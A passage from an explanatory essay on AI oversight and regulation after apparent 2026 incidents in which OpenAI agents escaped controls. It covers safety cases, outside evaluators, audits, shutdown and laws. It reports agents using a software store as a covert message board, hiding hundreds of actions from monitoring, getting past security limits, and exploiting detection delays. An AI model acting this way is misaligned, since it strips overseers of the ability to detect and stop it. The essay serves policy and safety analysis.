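- Staff who receive the alarm will be able to stop every agent involved.

Each claim in a safety case needs its own evidence, and a reviewer can challenge the claims one at a time. OpenAI moved some way towards this in August, when it said it would gather more evidence of alignment before going ahead with its largest run. But OpenAI both wrote the requirements and judged whether it had met them, whereas a regulator can reject the safety case for an oil platform.

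Clean test results prove less than they seem to. If $n$ independent attempts to escape all fail, the true escape rate could still, at the usual 95% level of confidence, be as high as about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 failed escape attempts, the escape rate could still be 0.3%, and a run with 20,000 agents might then produce 60 escapes. A developer would need about 60,000 failed attempts, with no successes, to expect no more than one escape. The count has to restart after a major repair because the repaired system is a different one.

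According to The Tribune, OpenAI concluded in October that its tests had revealed no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors detecting it. There may still be difficult ways to avoid detection, or easy ways to get online that trigger an alarm. Training may be acceptable despite these possibilities if the alarms work, but the case for it then depends entirely on the monitors.

### Evaluators inside the companies

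Outside testers have usually received models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because the July attack arose much earlier in development. Testers who see only the finished model also learn nothing about who watches the company's internal agents or what staff do after an alarm. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and adjust its behaviour. Apollo tests models for a living and wants to become an embedded evaluator, but the July attack supports its argument. Most of the agents in that attack ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release, so pre-release testers would never have examined it.

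Anthropic has gone furthest in opening up to outside evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has given a team from METR access like that of its own employees. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six-person team has office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged documents and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing the hidden text.

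Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review.

OpenAI tried a smaller version from 21 July to 11 August, with one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research. The researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's programming agents to get around security limits and act with all of a user's permissions. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and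 the public received a broad summary.

Two people found serious problems in three weeks, which is a strong argument for letting more people in and a reason to doubt that six are enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. The agents in the July incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Six evaluators each reading 500 a day would need over three weeks to read them all.

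Bank examiners also have the power of the state behind them, which METR lacks. METR can warn the public but can't order Anthropic to stop. Anthropic also chose METR, and a company that disliked its evaluator's findings could choose another next year. Publishing the terms of access would at least make such a change visible. METR has asked developers to disclose their limits and redactions and to allow private interviews with staff.

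### Audits and incident reports

Unlike an evaluator, who looks for dangers, an auditor checks whether a company does what its rules require, so the quality of those rules limits how useful an audit can be.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, relies heavily on audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of checks. The companies promise to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and give the results to a committee of independent directors.

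On 3 December the government and the companies added deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company should have its internal team and outside auditor by 31 December 2026. The minimum internal standards, which the companies will write themselves, are not due until 31 January 2027, so an auditor could spend the first month without agreed standards to audit against.

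Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord's audit terms. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells such audits and would gain from stricter terms, but the question is a good one because an auditor whom the company selects and pays has a reason to be lenient.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues tested a remedy on a group of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. They assigned auditors to the factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became far less likely to report falsely that a factory met pollution limits, and the factories then polluted less. AI companies could pay into a similar fund, but the system would be harder to run because alignment is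 harder to measure than smoke and few people are qualified to audit AI.

Incident reporting needs a definition of an incident, a deadline and somebody to receive the report, but not agreed standards or many experts. OpenAI has now told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents that would have stayed hidden without its review. An earlier duty to report might have prevented the July attack. OpenAI's staff discovered on 27 June that agents were using the software store as a message board. A report within 72 hours would have reached a regulator by 30 June, 11 days before the agents entered Hugging Face. But this works only if the law counts the discovery as an incident and the regulator understands why a message board matters.

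### Why an off switch may not be enough

Pulling the plug, an answer people often give to doomsday scenarios, works if they notice the problem in time, can reach every copy of the system, and are willing to lose what it does for them. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise treat shutdown as dependent on the whole arrangement around an AI, which includes more than a switch.

Detecting a problem has taken much longer than shutting an agent down. OpenAI now runs small detectors on every piece of text that certain models produce, and passes suspicious cases to more powerful programs that examine the agent's actions and reasoning. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem, and staff then have the 30 minutes already described to show that the alarm is false. An agent could therefore have an hour, enough for about 160 actions at the pace of the July attack. Monitoring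 also takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, which gives a company under pressure to cut costs a reason to reduce it.

A developer can fairly easily reach every copy of a model that runs only on its own machines, though even there OpenAI overlooked one version in July. This is harder when customers run copies in their own data centres, and a developer cannot switch off a model that anyone can download.

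A government could instead shut down the computing centres, but a large centre may also hold hospital records and process payments. *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, by Goemans and colleagues, suggests governing AI partly through the cloud companies that rent out computers. Those companies could cut off one customer and leave the others running, provided they know which machines are running which model. Without a record of this, an emergency order would be hard to carry out.

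Willingness is the condition that 2026 tested least. Take a company with sales of $50 billion a year, which loses about $137 million for each day that it turns everything off. If an alarm has a probability $p$ of being real, and a day's shutdown would prevent a disaster costing $H$, then stopping is worth its cost $c$ when

$$p > \frac{c}{H}$$

For a disaster costing $100 billion, that means any alarm with more than about a 0.14% chance of being real. But if the company expects to pay only a tenth of the damage, its threshold is ten times as high, so it would keep operating despite alarms that everyone else would want it to take seriously.

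The decision to stop a service gets harder as customers come to depend on it. A hospital that has dismissed its schedulers will beg the company to keep the service running. Developers and their customers could prepare with drills, such as an announced one-hour shutdown every few months during which the hospital uses its old methods. The drills would be inconvenient, but they would quickly show which customers had no fallback.

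### What the laws require

| Measure | Who must act | Start | Penalty | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX | Signed 29 September 2026 | None | Models |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation | Models |
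| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of advanced models | 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Models |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Companies that offer such models in the EU | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Models, with separate rules for some uses |
| US–China dialogue | The two governments | Agreed September 2026 | None | Whatever they choose to discuss |

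Only the European penalty is large enough to worry a big developer. For a company with $50 billion in sales, a 3% fine is $1.5 billion, while New York's maximum fine for a repeat violation is less than an hour's sales. The European Commission can also demand information, test a model itself, and require a company to restrict or withdraw it, which is the closest any measure in the table comes to letting a public authority shut a model down.

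These laws do not clearly cover incidents like those of 2026. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if somebody is killed or injured, and the July agents hurt nobody. Deceiving the developer to get around its controls can also count, so such a case might still have to be reported. The EU's duties apply mainly to models that companies put on the European market, and the experimental model behind most of the attack was for internal use.

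Some states want outside checks as well as reports. SB 315 in Illinois provides for audits from 2028. In California, one bill (SB 813) would give independent verification organisations a role, and another (AB 1405) would set up a register of AI auditors. State laws may not last, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge those that conflict with his policy.

The American measures in the table apply to robots, laboratories and power stations only through the AI models inside them. The EU's AI Act has rules for AI that helps run electricity and water supplies, but a law that took effect in July postponed those rules to December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

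The agreement with China has the least legal force but possibly the greatest potential. According to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), it includes a channel for reporting AI incidents. If a swarm spread across both countries' networks, a quick call could stop one government from mistaking it for an attack by the other. The channel doesn't oblige either government to answer a call or to slow AI development.

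### Slow down, or regulate what AI touches?

Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed embedded evaluators, coordination among companies and cooperation among governments. The best argument for his position is that safeguards are visibly behind. OpenAI's agents escaped from defences that the company had just strengthened, and outside reviewers keep finding weaknesses. If a few weeks of concentrated work repaired that much, a longer halt would probably allow more repairs.

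Coordination is the difficult part. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August of an "incredible feeling of urgency" and the need to prepare for similar advances outside the company. Any company that feels this way will hesitate to stop alone. But competitors that agree to limit what they produce risk breaking competition law, so a joint slowdown would probably need government permission.

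The current American government is unlikely to encourage one. Trump does not share the fears about AI and says nobody can put a brake on its development, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that his vice president prefers working with the companies to regulating them. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors.

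That suspicion is fair, since a rule that costs $10 million a year would bankrupt a start-up but barely affect OpenAI. Revenue thresholds like California's solve much of this problem. Despite his scepticism, Ferguson has opened an investigation into several AI companies and wants existing laws strictly enforced, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

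Mueller, who rejects the idea of artificial general intelligence, also opposes general restrictions on AI. The alternative is to regulate by sector. Software can do physical harm only through something physical, and the dangerous things already have regulators. Inspectors license nuclear plants, medicines agencies approve drugs, and aviation authorities certify aircraft. These regulators know the technology they oversee, and they can close a plant today without first deciding whether a model is superintelligent. A relief valve or a check on DNA orders also works against a human attacker, so it is useful even if the doomsday scenarios are wrong.

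Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue that testing a model alone is a less and less reliable guide to what people can do with it. A small model can match a larger one if it is allowed to work longer on each answer. People can also add tools that the developer never tried, or restricted data such as undisclosed software flaws. In one study they cite, specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation. A rule that applies only to models above a certain size will miss a smaller model with better tools or data.

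But they want rules for systems, companies and cloud services as well as models, and the 2026 incidents suggest they are right. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a research cluster, which no sector regulator inspects. No power or medicines agency would have seen the warnings in May and June. The same flawed model may also be used in hospitals, banks and power companies at once. Each regulator would then see a small local fault, and only the developer could see the pattern. Sector rules protect better against a particular kind of physical damage, but they can't replace somebody with the authority to inspect the laboratory and stop a run.

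The Trump administration hopes existing law will fill this gap. Its new Super Intelligence Force is considering how liability laws could apply to AI companies and should report around the start of February 2027. The threat of lawsuits makes companies careful about harm they could afford to pay for, but it works poorly for larger harms. A company worth $1 trillion has no more to lose from a $10 trillion disaster than from a $1 trillion one, and nobody could sue after human extinction.
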